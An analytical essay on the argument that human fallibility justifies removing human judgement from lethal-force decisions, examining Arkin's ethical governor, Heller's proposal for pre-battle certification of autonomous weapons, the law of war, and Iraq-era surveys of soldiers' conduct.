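# Human fallibility as an argument for removing human judgement from lethal force decisions

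## The argument and the terms it uses

The fallibility argument is that people in combat decide badly because they are frightened, angry, tired and biased, whereas machines feel no fear and need no sleep. On this view, machines with good enough sensors and software will follow the law of war better than soldiers do, and armed forces should then remove human judgement from individual decisions to use lethal force. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) quotes a plain version that Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command gave in 2005: "They don't get hungry. They're not afraid. They don't forget their orders." Johnson said machines would do a better job than humans.

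The argument's main proponents are the roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), and the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that states at talks in Geneva agreed in November 2026 to spend two years developing an international instrument on the weapons Arkin and Heller defend, but without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

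### Four premises and a conclusion

Step by step, the argument runs as follows.

1. Soldiers make mistakes and commit crimes in war because of limits of the human mind and body.
2. Machines do not have those limits.
3. Machines will therefore come to comply with the law of war better than soldiers do.
4. Whoever, or whatever, complies better should make the decision.

Conclusion: human judgement should come out of the individual decision to use lethal force.

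Premise 1 covers both mistakes, such as a sentry taking a farmer's spade for a rifle, and crimes, such as a sentry shooting a prisoner to avenge a friend. It attributes both to what people are like. Heller sorts the relevant human limits into cognitive biases, physiological limits such as exhaustion, the constraints of the situation (noise, heat, lack of time), negative emotions, and social biases such as groupthink. Arkin concludes that it is "unrealistic to expect normal human beings by their very nature to adhere" to the law amid the horror of the battlefield, even with training. The word "because" in the premise matters, since people can kill unlawfully for other reasons. Fear and fatigue do not explain a massacre that officers plan calmly and their men carry out calmly.

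Premise 2 is only about the human weaknesses a machine lacks, such as fear and fatigue. A robot with no drive to preserve itself can hold its fire when a soldier would be too afraid to wait. It also need not suffer from what Arkin calls scenario fulfilment, the tendency under stress to fit new information to what one already expects and to ignore what contradicts it. But a weapon also needs certain abilities to comply with the law, such as telling a fighter from a bystander, so premise 3 has to be a separate claim.

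That claim is a forecast about how machines will compare with human soldiers. Arkin expects robots to behave better in battle than soldiers can, though not perfectly. Heller's standard is that machines comply at least as well as human soldiers. Neither thought machines had met his standard when he wrote. Arkin describes his own design work as very preliminary and counts the recognition of combatants among its "daunting problems", and Heller grants that nothing guarantees machines will ever comply that well. Heller is confident because he thinks technology is far more likely to improve than human decision-making is. Such a forecast is hard to test, since present-day machines could fail without refuting it or succeed at easier tasks without establishing it.

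Premise 4 moves the argument from what will happen to what ought to happen. It assumes that fewer wrongful deaths are better than more, whoever or whatever does the shooting. Heller adds a legal version, in which the law of war's duty to take constant care to spare civilians would require a state to send an autonomous weapon instead of soldiers if doing so could reduce civilian harm. Someone could accept the earlier premises, including the forecast, and still reject this one.

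### Strong and weak conclusions

Under the strong conclusion, people still write the targeting rules, choose the class of target and switch the weapon on, but no one judges the particular truck or man at the moment of attack. Heller holds that an autonomous weapon executes rules that people wrote and does not "decide" anything in the way a soldier does. Under one such rule, which he takes from another lawyer, the weapon fires if a camera image matches a stored image with a probability above 95 per cent, and otherwise keeps searching.

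Heller regards that as a gain. He writes that when it comes to complying with the law, "humans are the problem, not the solution". Many critics of autonomous weapons demand meaningful human control, which means that people understand and influence each use of force enough to be responsible for it (the critics disagree about what exactly this takes). Heller would replace it with meaningful human certification, a term he borrows from M.L. Cummings. Certification requires people to select a lawful target, group of targets or class of targets, and to satisfy themselves that the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as soldiers could. They do both before the fighting starts, when they have time to think and are not under fire.

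Several weaker conclusions are available to someone who accepts that soldiers are fallible.

- **Machines advise people.** The American air-defence system SAGE, which dates from the late 1950s, combined radar reports into tracks and highlighted which defences could reach a target. Its operators then ordered the engagement, as the think tank CNAS (2021) describes.
- **Machines block unlawful human shots.** Heller discusses weapons with basic legal rules coded in so firmly that neither operator nor commander could override them. Such a weapon would refuse to attack anything it classed as civilian, even on a direct order. The same coding in a weapon that a person aims would give the machine a veto and leave the person every decision to fire.
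- **Machines decide, but only in narrow missions.** In the older, 2012 version of its policy the US Department of Defense allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against attacks that come too fast or in too great numbers, and it barred them from selecting humans as targets.

Arkin mentions a still milder use, in which robots serve in mixed teams with soldiers, watch everybody's conduct and report violations.

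These versions rest on much weaker assumptions than the strong one. Advice is worth having if it improves a fallible person's decisions, and the person can still overrule it. A veto requires a machine that recognises unlawful targets well. Its false alarms may get soldiers killed by blocking lawful shots, but they never trigger unlawful ones. For a narrow mission, such as shooting down missiles over open sea, the forecast in premise 3 has to hold only for that mission. Proof that soldiers err supports the weaker versions as well as the strong one, so it is not by itself a reason to prefer the strong one.

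### Who would lose a role

Under the strong version, the soldier who fires loses the most, because he no longer chooses whether to fire. The commander still decides whether to launch and can set the area, the hours and the class of target, but no longer picks individual targets or weighs individual attacks. Others involved in the decision may never see a battlefield. Analysts work out whether the man in the video is the man on the target list, lawyers advise on whether a strike would be lawful, and civilian officials may have to approve a sensitive one. If a weapon finds its own target after launch, none of them has a named target to review, and they can examine only the weapon and its rules.

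The argument needs some adjustment for this last group. An analyst in an office is not afraid for his life, so premise 1 can apply to him only through bias, overload, groupthink and time pressure. Heller distinguishes decisions made in the heat of battle from those made in the cooler moments before it, and reviewers fall on both sides of that distinction. A lawyer with ten minutes to clear a strike is in much the same position as the soldier, while one with three weeks is closer to the programmer, whose judgement Heller wants to keep.

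### Weapons, software and human roles

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US definition of January 2023 is nearly identical and includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). It no longer has the word "human" before "operator", but the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the text still defines an operator as a person.

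To meet the definition, a weapon must both select and engage its targets unaided. A missile that homes in on a tank chosen by a gunner engages its target unaided but does not select it. A sentry gun that shoots at anything moving in its sector does both, and *Warfare* classes it as autonomous even though somebody can switch it off. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) warns that the term "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people routinely conflate the categories.

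AI targeting software, by contrast, proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve or reject, and does not fire weapons itself. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects in development. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that a congressional watchdog surveyed officials on ten of them, including tools for identifying targets automatically, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. In principle, such software fits the weakest of the conclusions above, in which machines only advise.

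Specialists use three terms for a person's role in an attack. The person is "in the loop" if they must approve the attack before it happens, "on the loop" if they supervise a weapon that acts by itself unless they intervene, and "out of the loop" if they are absent once the weapon is running. Which term applies depends on more than the hardware. The defence company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final call on each engagement. That puts the operator in the loop in practice, according to a Just Security article. The same article gives the V2U, a Russian drone, as an example of a weapon with the operator out of the loop. Ukrainian intelligence calls the V2U autonomous, and it can reportedly choose and attack targets with no radio link to anyone.

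Human supervision can be weak. The US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, which shoot down incoming weapons, allow for human control, but *Warfare* points out that a person's ability to monitor and react is poor compared with the machine's. The strong conclusion removes both human approval and real-time supervision.

### Three legal duties

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. When defenders of the fallibility argument say machines would comply better with this law, they mainly mean three duties in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty.

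Distinction (Article 48) is the duty to attack only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in fighting, and military objects. An enemy soldier in uniform is a lawful target even when asleep, but not once he has surrendered. A civilian is not a lawful target, but loses that protection while carrying ammunition to the front line.

Proportionality (Article 51(5)(b)) forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Suppose a tank stands beside the pumping station that supplies a town. The attacker has to estimate how much military advantage destroying the tank would bring and how much losing the station would harm the town's civilians, and then judge whether the harm is excessive, although the two have no common unit. The test depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, so a bad outcome does not prove a breach.

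Precaution (Article 57(1)) requires constant care to spare civilians during an operation. For example, a crew ordered to bomb an ammunition depot next to a market should wait until the market has closed if the strike isn't urgent.

A machine might do well on one of these duties and badly on another, so the forecast in premise 3 needs to be tested separately for each. Recognising a uniform is largely a matter of seeing, but judging that destroying one tank doesn't justify the loss of a town's water requires weighing military gain against harm to civilians.

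### Which evidence bears on which premise

Evidence of how often soldiers err or commit crimes comes from surveys of troops, military records and inquiries into mistaken attacks. The causes are harder to establish. Researchers can vary stress, fatigue or time pressure in experiments and count the resulting wrong shots, while historical evidence can show whether civilians were killed out of passion or according to a plan.

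Experiments on machines can test whether they lack the faults in question and whether they have others. To test the forecast of better compliance directly, researchers would have to give soldiers and machines the same task under the same conditions and count errors in the same way. Wartime use of AI targeting software is less direct evidence, because a person approves each target and the results reflect the person and the software together. Interpreting those results also requires evidence about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

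No measurement can establish that whichever complies better with the law, human or machine, should make lethal force decisions, because that conclusion requires moral and legal argument. Policy documents and opinion polls show what governments and publics will accept, and so whether anyone is likely to act on the conclusion, but not whether it is right.

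## The case for replacing the soldier's judgement

Arkin gives six reasons for expecting robots to follow the law of war better than soldiers do. Some of these reasons are much stronger than others, and some would apply equally to a machine that never decided to fire at anyone.

### Arkin's six reasons

The most convincing reason is that a robot doesn't have to protect itself. A sentry who can't tell whether the man walking towards him has a bomb under his coat must decide whether to shoot before the man is close enough to kill him. A robot can let the man come closer and fire only if he does something hostile. If it waits too long, the army loses a machine. Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, adds that soldiers learn to accept risk on behalf of civilians, but that some find this hard in practice.

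A robot doesn't need great intelligence to wait before firing, but it can wait safely only when nobody else is in danger. A robot guarding a squad puts the squad at risk by waiting. The pilot of a remotely controlled drone is also out of danger, so an army can get much of the same benefit while leaving the decision to a person.

Engineers can also build robots without anger. A soldier whose friend died that morning may want revenge, and Arkin cites a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq in which the angrier ones were more likely to mistreat civilians. But Arkin doesn't want to leave out everything that resembles emotion. One problem he lists as unsolved is how a robot should adjust its rules and behaviour after breaking a norm, which he thinks will involve "affective processing". The science writer Paul Hyman, who interviewed him, links to a video from the project about building guilt into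 a robot.

Scenario fulfilment is another fault that a designer might avoid. Once a crew under stress has decided that an approaching aircraft is hostile, its members may take each new radar reading as confirmation. Arkin thinks this helped cause the USS Vincennes to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A program can give late readings as much weight as early ones, but a badly written program can let an early misclassification bias how it interprets later readings. Arkin claims only that robots "need not be vulnerable" to the fault.

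He also expects robots to have better information. They could carry radar that works through walls, radar that builds up a detailed image as the aircraft moves, microphones, and seismic detectors that pick up movement through the ground. They could combine these readings with intelligence reports far faster than a person can. But an officer could view the same sensor readings on a screen. If the radar shows six people in a room, neither the officer nor the robot could determine from that image whether they are fighters.

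Only the point about speed counts against having a person decide, since someone who must read and approve everything slows the decision down. The delay matters a great deal when a missile is seconds away, but less with a man on a roof, who will usually still be there half a minute later.

The remaining reason is that robots in teams of soldiers and robots could monitor everyone's conduct. Many soldiers in the 2006 survey would not commit to reporting a comrade who had killed a civilian. A robot's recording doesn't depend on loyalty, and Arkin suggests that the robot's presence alone might deter crimes. An unarmed robot with a camera would record and deter crimes just as well.

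Arkin also lists explanations for why troops commit war crimes, and not all of them fit his argument. Revenge after heavy losses, immaturity and frustration are the soldier's own failings, but weak leadership, unclear orders and pressure for a high body count come from commanders. An officer who wants a high body count could loosen the definition of a target in a robot's software, and the robot would apply the new definition without qualms. For Arkin's purposes, the robot therefore needs to be calm and also to have the law of war built into its software, in a form that the people giving orders can't easily alter.

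### How the ethical governor works

Arkin's laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed the ethical governor for this purpose. It is named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines running within safe limits. The governor sits between the robot's ordinary control software and its weapons. When the software selects an action, such as bombing a truck, the governor lets it through only if it belongs to the set of permitted lethal actions. Otherwise, the governor blocks the action, shows the operator which rule prevented it, and sends the problem back for replanning.

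People write the rules beforehand. Each rule is a record containing a plain description, its source, an on/off switch, and a logical formula that a computer can evaluate. Some rules are prohibitions, which come from the law of war or from the rules of engagement (the orders on when a force may shoot on a given mission). Others are obligations, such as an order to attack enemy fighters in a certain area. The rules of engagement change with the mission. The law of war stays in long-term memory, and changing it requires what the designers call two-key permission.

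The governor applies the rules to facts about each possible target and its surroundings. Perception software labels the target, for example as a combatant or a noncombatant, and gives the label a certainty score, λ. The target counts as "discriminated" only if λ reaches a threshold, τ, that people set before the mission. Other statements describe the surroundings, such as whether the target is inside the area of attack or near a hospital. The governor re-evaluates all these statements each time the control software proposes an action.

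A proposed shot has to pass four checks.

1. The robot has authority to use lethal force, there is a military need for the attack, and a person has accepted responsibility.
2. Certainty about the target reaches the threshold.
3. Every active prohibition is false.
4. At least one active obligation is true.

In logical notation, with D for a discriminated target, F for the prohibitions and O for the obligations, checks 2 to 4 come to this:

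D ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ F₂ ∨ … ∨ Fₙ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ O₂ ∨ … ∨ Oₘ)

The governor is stricter than the law, which lets a soldier shoot any enemy combatant who is still in the fight. The robot also needs an obligation, meaning a standing instruction that requires the shot. If a target has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight, the software reclassifies him as a noncombatant and signals friendly forces to take him prisoner.

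If a shot passes, the software searches for a proportionate way to carry it out. It starts with the most effective weapon and considers every position from which that weapon would destroy the target. It discards positions that would break a prohibition, estimates the "carnage" from each of the others, and selects the one with the lowest estimate. If that estimate is too high for the target's military importance, or if no lawful position exists, the software repeats the search with a less effective weapon, and it does not attack if there are no weapons left to try.

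This search does not always find the attack that harms the fewest civilians, because it stops at the first weapon with an acceptable position and may never check a weaker one that would have hurt nobody. That is hard to reconcile with the duty of constant care to spare civilians, although a programmer could easily fix it by making the software compare all the weapons before choosing.

Suppose that an armed drone finds a dozen enemy fighters outside a mosque, in an area where its orders require it to attack fighters. The perception software identifies them with 95 per cent confidence, above the threshold of 90, so they count as a discriminated target and the drone is obliged to attack. But one of the rules that Arkin's team coded protects cultural property, including religious buildings, by forbidding attacks on discriminated targets close to a cultural landmark. The drone therefore holds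 its fire, reports the rule and carries on with its mission.

An hour later the drone finds the same men in two trucks on a road near a farmhouse. The prohibition no longer applies, so the software looks for a way to attack, starting with a large bomb. Every position that would destroy the trucks would also bring down the farmhouse, where the software expects four people to die, which is over the limit for this target. It then considers a small missile. Fired from the north, the missile would throw fragments into the farmyard, but from the south it would throw them into an empty field, so the drone attacks from the south.

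The two most important numbers in this example come from outside the governor. The first is the perception software's 95 per cent certainty. If the software mistakes a dozen farm workers for fighters with the same certainty, the governor will approve killing them without any error in its own logic. The second is the limit on how many civilian deaths are acceptable in an attack on two trucks. Somebody has to set that limit before the drone takes off, and setting it is the judgement that proportionality requires.

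### The limits Arkin sets

Arkin built the governor on what he calls a major assumption, that machines will eventually distinguish targets accurately in the confusion of battle. He also lists recognising people who are out of the fight as an unsolved problem. He thinks robots will manage this, "but not soon and not easily". His laboratory tested its prototype only in simulation.

Arkin (2015) would restrict the weapons to specialised missions, such as clearing rooms, dealing with snipers or guarding the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. He thinks "bounded morality" is enough there, meaning that the machine has to behave well only in the situations its designers built it for. He wants the weapons used in intense wars between states, not in counterinsurgencies, so that they meet few civilians. He also wants them to work alongside soldiers, and people to be able to override them while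 they are running. He supports a moratorium until researchers know whether the humanitarian benefit is real, and says he would not be averse to a ban if that benefit can't be achieved.

These limits make his position easier to defend, but they also reduce what it offers. When rooms are being cleared in a town, there may well be a family behind the next door. The override returns control to the soldier whose fear and anger were the reason for building the robot, and if he is in the same firefight he will be no calmer than before. Misusing the override does little harm to civilians if it can only stop an attack, but if it can also order one, an angry soldier can use it to bypass the governor.

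How far Arkin removes people also depends on definitions. In a chapter for UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office, he writes that a human is still in the loop "at the highest level" even when nobody confirms the attack, because the robot must have a mission to carry out. Most specialists would say that a human who never approves individual attacks is on the loop at best. Umbrello, De Bellis and Torres go further than Arkin, arguing that once autonomous weapons are sophisticated enough, ethical ones should replace people in war altogether.

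Human Rights Watch has described the use of precision-guided weapons in cities as a moral imperative, and Arkin thinks the same reasoning would apply to a robot that reduced civilian deaths. But a guided bomb flies more accurately to a target that a person has chosen, so someone can consistently want accurate bombs and object to a machine choosing the target. Arkin also says that researchers who think machines can never outperform soldiers, even in narrow missions, are in effect saying that artificial intelligence is unattainable. That doesn't follow, because a camera may never pick up what makes a man a civilian, whereas a chess program has the whole position available to it.

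Nobody outside the laboratory seems to have committed to using the governor in a weapon. Arkin told Hyman that he got "little or no feedback" from the Department of Defense, though it kept talking to him. The governor was also meant to send messages to military lawyers for review after an action, in the hope of discouraging soldiers from illegal attacks. Arkin told Weng in an interview for the website Robohub that his group had developed a version of the governor for health care.

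### Heller's objection to the idealised soldier

Arkin's critics mostly focus on what his machines can't do. Heller replies that when they say a machine will never match a soldier's grasp of a situation, they picture someone who sees accurately, reasons well, sets his emotions aside and does what he meant to do. Heller thinks no such person exists in combat. He supports this with a long review of experiments on stereotyping, exhaustion, stress and anger, and concludes that the fair comparison is between machines and soldiers as they are.

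Before discussing the soldier's faults, Heller argues that distinguishing combatants from civilians is easier than critics claim. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist who opposes autonomous weapons, holds that in a war against fighters without uniforms, one needs "human understanding of other people's intentions" to know whom to attack. Heller answers that the legal distinction depends mostly on what people wear and do, and that a machine needs only object recognition to identify an enemy uniform.

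Surrender works the same way, according to Heller. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that the signs of surrender vary between places and types of unit, so recognising it means recognising an intention. Heller points to the commentary of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which lists a few accepted signals. Soldiers lay down their weapons and raise their hands, or wave a white flag. Aircrews waggle their aircraft's wings, and ships stop firing and lower their flags. A soldier who means to give up but shows no sign of it remains a target, and one who raises his hands is protected even if the other side suspects a trick.

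Heller doubts that soldiers would spot a fake surrender more often than machines would. Fake surrenders have fooled people for centuries, and fighters would have given them up if they didn't work. A machine could learn to notice a man reaching for the rifle he has just put down, and it could take the risk of holding fire until he did.

It is harder to tell whether a civilian has joined in the fighting, though Heller again finds that outward acts, such as firing at soldiers or marking targets for an attack, often show it. Under the ICRC's guidance, the purpose of the act counts, not the person's state of mind. But Heller accepts that some acts are ambiguous and that intention matters in those cases.

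This is persuasive as a reading of the law, and it answers the claim that a machine must understand people before it can comply at all. It is weaker evidence that machines can do the recognising. Heller cites a Chinese company's system that sorted photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories with 94.78 per cent accuracy, about as well as people do, and a commercial scanner that recognises certain kinds of weapon with nearly 95 per cent certainty. Sorting photographs of goods doesn't test whether a system can recognise targets through smoke or when they are trying to hide.

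Even a true 95 per cent accuracy can be far too low. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 people in a market are carrying rifles, and a detector is right 95 per cent of the time about both the armed and the unarmed. It will flag 95 of the people with rifles and 495 of the 9,900 without them, so about five out of every six people it flags will be unarmed. Heller himself faults commanders for neglecting such base rates when they identify a target. Designers of autonomous weapons have to allow for them too, and for the fact that carrying a rifle does not by itself amount to taking a direct part in fighting.

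### The children with toy guns

Human Rights Watch illustrates what machines would miss with the example of two children playing with toy guns near a soldier. Their frightened mother runs after them, shouting at them to stop. A human soldier would recognise a worried parent and a game, but an autonomous weapon might identify them as two armed people and a third running towards it.

Heller considers three versions of the scene. If the guns look like toys, the only question is whether the weapon can distinguish a toy from a rifle, and he thinks machines are well suited to that. If the toys look completely real, the best evidence is probably what the mother is shouting. A machine could understand "Put your toys down" at least as well as a soldier could, and better if the soldier doesn't speak her language. If the toys look real and she shouts nothing useful, Heller concedes that a person would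 be better at seeing that she fears a terrible misunderstanding, and that there is "no question" that a person would be better at recognising play.

Heller then makes the soldier a new recruit who has not slept for thirty-six hours, is terrified of dying and recently saw a close friend killed. There is now heavy fighting around him, it is hot and very loud, and the boys are fifteen. To hold his fire, he has to see from the mother's face that she is frightened and not angry, recognise that the boys are playing, conclude that they are not taking part in the fighting, and lower his weapon before he shoots in self-defence. If he fails at any step, the boys may die. Heller says that a soldier can be able to make the right decision and still not make it.

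Heller's passage about the tired soldier is the best in his article, and it seriously weakens the original example. It shows that a tired recruit could easily get this wrong and kill the boys, but not that a machine would get it right. Heller describes a soldier who has gone thirty-six hours without sleep, but he never considers a machine with dust on its lens, or three other people shouting over the mother. He has also already said that the machine is worse at recognising play in the hardest version of the example, so it might kill the boys too.

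A better defence, borrowed from Arkin, is that a robot that can risk being damaged could hold its fire until somebody shoots. It would then spare the boys without understanding their game or their mother's behaviour. This would work for a robot patrolling alone, but less well in the scene Human Rights Watch describes, where a soldier is standing next to the children. A robot with orders to protect him would have the same reason to fire early.

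### Weighing military gain against civilian harm

Heller acknowledges that his argument is harder to make for proportionality than for distinction. Armed forces already have methods for estimating civilian harm that engineers could program into a weapon. Estimating the military advantage and judging whether the harm is excessive are much harder. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war who is sympathetic to autonomous weapons, thought it unlikely that machines would soon make robust judgements of military advantage, because battles are so complicated and changeable.

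More computing power would not answer the critics' objection here. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argues that lives and military objectives have no fixed values to compare, and that people partly set those values as they judge. The legal scholar Jarna Petman says that different circumstances call for different answers, so nobody can write the rule down in advance. Elliot Winter, who defends the weapons, proposes using lives as a common unit, comparing the number of civilians an attack would kill with the number of lives the military gain would save. Heller agrees with the critics, because choosing the numbers already involves a value judgement.

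The ethical governor compares estimated carnage with a limit based on military necessity. It can apply that limit without fatigue or anger, but it can't detect when the limit has become outdated within days because the enemy is retreating and destroying its tanks matters much less.

Heller's main reply is that soldiers are no better at judging proportionality. The legal standard is ambiguous, and some military lawyers doubt that soldiers can apply it either. A cruise missile can take fifteen minutes to arrive, and civilians may walk into the area in the meantime. He adds that many missions hardly raise the problem. There are few civilians around a submarine, and a very important target (he suggests a bin Laden) would justify all but massive civilian harm. These exceptions support using autonomous weapons in particular cases, but not the general claim that machines will judge proportionality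 better than soldiers. The argument that soldiers are also bad at it shows at most that the two are equal.

He thinks accuracy decides an otherwise even comparison in favour of autonomous weapons. A weapon that hits precisely what it is aimed at causes less accidental harm, so fewer of its attacks come close to the legal limit. But that precision comes from the missile and its guidance, and an army could use the same missile with a person choosing the target.

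### Why Heller wants approval before the battle

Sharkey accepts that soldiers often fail, and recommends spending the money on training them better, monitoring them more closely, holding them more accountable and researching where their ethical reasoning breaks down. Heller has little hope that this would work. A review for the US Army noted that techniques such as making soldiers think of the opposite of what they are about to do take time, which soldiers in contact with the enemy may not have. A Canadian defence review found that warning people about their biases doesn't reliably help. Training in statistics works on simple tasks, and people decide somewhat better when told they will have to answer for the decision. Trying to suppress an emotion can make it stronger.

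According to Heller, one remedy that does work is getting people to think slowly. Most biases come from quick, intuitive judgement, which psychologists call Type 1 thinking, rather than from slow, deliberate reasoning (Type 2). Soldiers under fire can't switch to Type 2 thinking, but people who choose targets and approve weapons before the battle can, which is why Heller prefers meaningful human certification to meaningful human control.

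The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars critical of the weapons, says that human control requires a person to have full awareness of the target area, enough time to think about the target, and a way to call off the attack quickly. Heller objects that this person is effectively a soldier. The person has to follow a changing scene and decide within seconds whether someone dies, so most of what distorts a soldier's judgement will affect them too.

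A controller supervising a machine may trust it too much and approve whatever it proposes, or trust it too little and override it when it is right. Constant watching wears him out, but if he relaxes until the machine finds a target, he has to switch suddenly from boredom to full concentration, which people do badly. Heller expects these problems to get worse as weapons become faster and operate in swarms, because a person who struggles to supervise one weapon can't supervise fifty.

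Certification avoids these conditions, since the people who do it are rested and can ask for more data. Heller says that they are less biased, though not free of bias, and he must be right as far as fear, fatigue and haste go.

Heller lists groupthink among the faults of soldiers, but it is the only one he leaves out when he compares soldiers with the people who certify weapons. His source for the idea is a book by the psychologist Irving Janis about policy decisions, which committees make with plenty of time. A certification board is such a committee. Its members may have spent years on a weapon, and their superiors may badly want it in service.

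The board also has to judge situations it can't see. A soldier who meets the children with the toy guns can see them, but the board would have to imagine them, or something like them, months earlier and test whether the weapon copes. Any mistake the board makes then goes into every copy of the weapon, whereas an exhausted recruit makes his mistake once. Since Heller requires the weapon to perform at least as well as soldiers would, the board also needs a reliable measure of how well soldiers perform on the same mission. Heller points out that the people approving a weapon can study its performance on earlier missions before sending it on another. That would catch some faults that testing missed, but only after the weapon had gone into battle with them.

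## What surveys and records show about soldiers' conduct

Most of Arkin's evidence about how soldiers behave comes from a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq. He takes twelve findings from the survey's report, *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General, 2006).

### The 2006 survey in Iraq

In 2006, commanders in Iraq asked for questions about ethics in the Army's fourth survey of the mental health of its troops there, because they wanted to improve training. Harben (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*, reports that a team under Colonel Carl Castro, a military psychiatry chief, gave anonymous questionnaires to 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines and held group discussions. According to an Associated Press report in the Sun Journal, the team chose units that had seen the most combat, so the results don't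 describe the whole force.

About 10 per cent of the troops reported mistreating noncombatants by needlessly damaging or destroying Iraqi property, or hitting or kicking someone. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that "All noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect" (as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*). Arkin notes that 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or get important information.

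The questions about reporting comrades used a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", so the troops who "did not agree" include those who chose the middle option, some of whom may have been unsure what they would do. The 17 per cent who agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents are a smaller group but more worrying, because they endorsed a view that contradicts the duty of distinction.

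The published numbers also conflict. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives counts for the same 1,320 soldiers. In its table, 44 per cent would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent, whereas Arkin's figure implies 55 per cent. The paper also reports that 13 per cent of soldiers admitted damaging property unnecessarily, which is hard to reconcile with a total of about 10 per cent for both kinds of mistreatment across soldiers and Marines, unless hardly any Marines admitted to either. Warner and colleagues calculate percentages from everyone surveyed, so unanswered questions may explain part of the gap. The exact percentages are less reliable than the general picture, in which a minority admits to mistreating civilians and a much larger share won't commit to reporting it.

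A more serious difficulty for the fallibility argument is that kicking a man or smashing his door does not involve a decision to use lethal force. An autonomous weapon that took over every decision to shoot would leave soldiers at checkpoints and in people's houses, where they could still do both. The survey questions most relevant to decisions to shoot are about the rules of engagement. In Warner and colleagues' table, 11 per cent of soldiers said members of their unit "modified" these rules to accomplish the mission, and 6 per cent said members ignored them. But these soldiers were describing their unit, so several could have had the same incident in mind, and not every breach of the rules involves firing at someone.

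When the results of the Pentagon's troop survey came out, Gale Pollock, the Army's acting surgeon general, said of the troops that "they're not acting on those thoughts" and credited their leaders, according to JURIST's *Pentagon troop survey finds abusing Iraqi non-combatants broadly accepted* (2007). Most troops had mistreated nobody, as she suggested, but about one in ten had reported doing so. Court and disciplinary records can't give a better count, because investigators often learn of an incident only if somebody reports it.

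### Anger, combat and leadership

Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated noncombatants as those with low levels. Harben reports about the same ratio for soldiers who had seen a lot of combat and for those who screened positive for a mental health problem. Violations were also more common among soldiers who had lost a member of their team. These findings fit the premise that soldiers do wrong because of strain and emotion, but the first three groups overlap heavily, since heavy fighting can cause both anger and mental health problems.

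Warner and colleagues tried to separate these causes in a later survey of 421 soldiers from one brigade. Those who screened positive for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) had about four times the odds of having damaged property or hit or kicked someone. The difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for combat exposure, depression, time outside the base, age, rank and other factors. Combat exposure still predicted mistreatment, with each extra point on a scale from 0 to 45 multiplying the odds by 1.07. Soldiers who spent more than twenty hours a week outside the base averaged 19 points and the others averaged 8, a gap that roughly doubles the odds.

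Only 28 soldiers in that sample had mistreated anyone or damaged property, which is very few for a model with so many factors, and depression narrowly missed statistical significance. Still, the result counts against the idea that a disorder explains most misconduct. The Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), a reply to Congress about the survey, suggests that service members may instead become guilty or depressed because of things they did in combat.

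The evidence on anger is better. *Unethical battlefield conduct reported by soldiers serving in the Iraq War* (Wilk, Bliese and colleagues, 2013) found that more aggressive soldiers reported more unethical conduct (β = 0.30). If this coefficient is standardised, as β usually is, the link is moderate and leaves most of the variation between soldiers unexplained. Certain combat experiences were also associated with unethical conduct.

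Some of the 2006 answers reflect poor instruction. Over a quarter of soldiers and a third of Marines did not agree that their sergeants and officers had made clear they must not mistreat noncombatants. Around three in ten had faced an ethical situation in which they didn't know how to respond, despite having received ethics training. *Engaged Leadership and Battlefield Ethics*, a military paper, lists poor training and poor unit discipline among the key indicators of misconduct. An army can correct these faults without replacing its soldiers.

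Better leadership may not be enough to improve soldiers' conduct, however. *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V* (Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General, 2008) reports the results of a repeat of the survey in autumn 2007, with about 2,300 soldiers in Iraq. Soldiers rated their leadership, cohesion and readiness higher than in 2006, had seen less combat, and considered their ethics training more adequate. Fewer reported that their unit modified the rules of engagement. Yet their own unethical behaviour had hardly changed, and they were no more willing to report a comrade.

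The 2007 survey also covers fatigue, which matters a great deal to Heller's argument. Soldiers averaged 5.6 hours of sleep a day, and those who slept too little reported more mental health problems and more trouble with their work. The main findings don't link lack of sleep to mistreating civilians.

### Marshall's 15 per cent

Arkin cites older figures alongside the 2006 survey. The most famous is from S. L. A. Marshall, a US Army historian in the Second World War, who claimed in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that only about 15 per cent of infantrymen fired at the enemy in an engagement, though some 80 per cent had the chance. Arkin describes the source as interviews with 400 men, but Marshall wrote of about 400 infantry companies, which would be tens of thousands of men.

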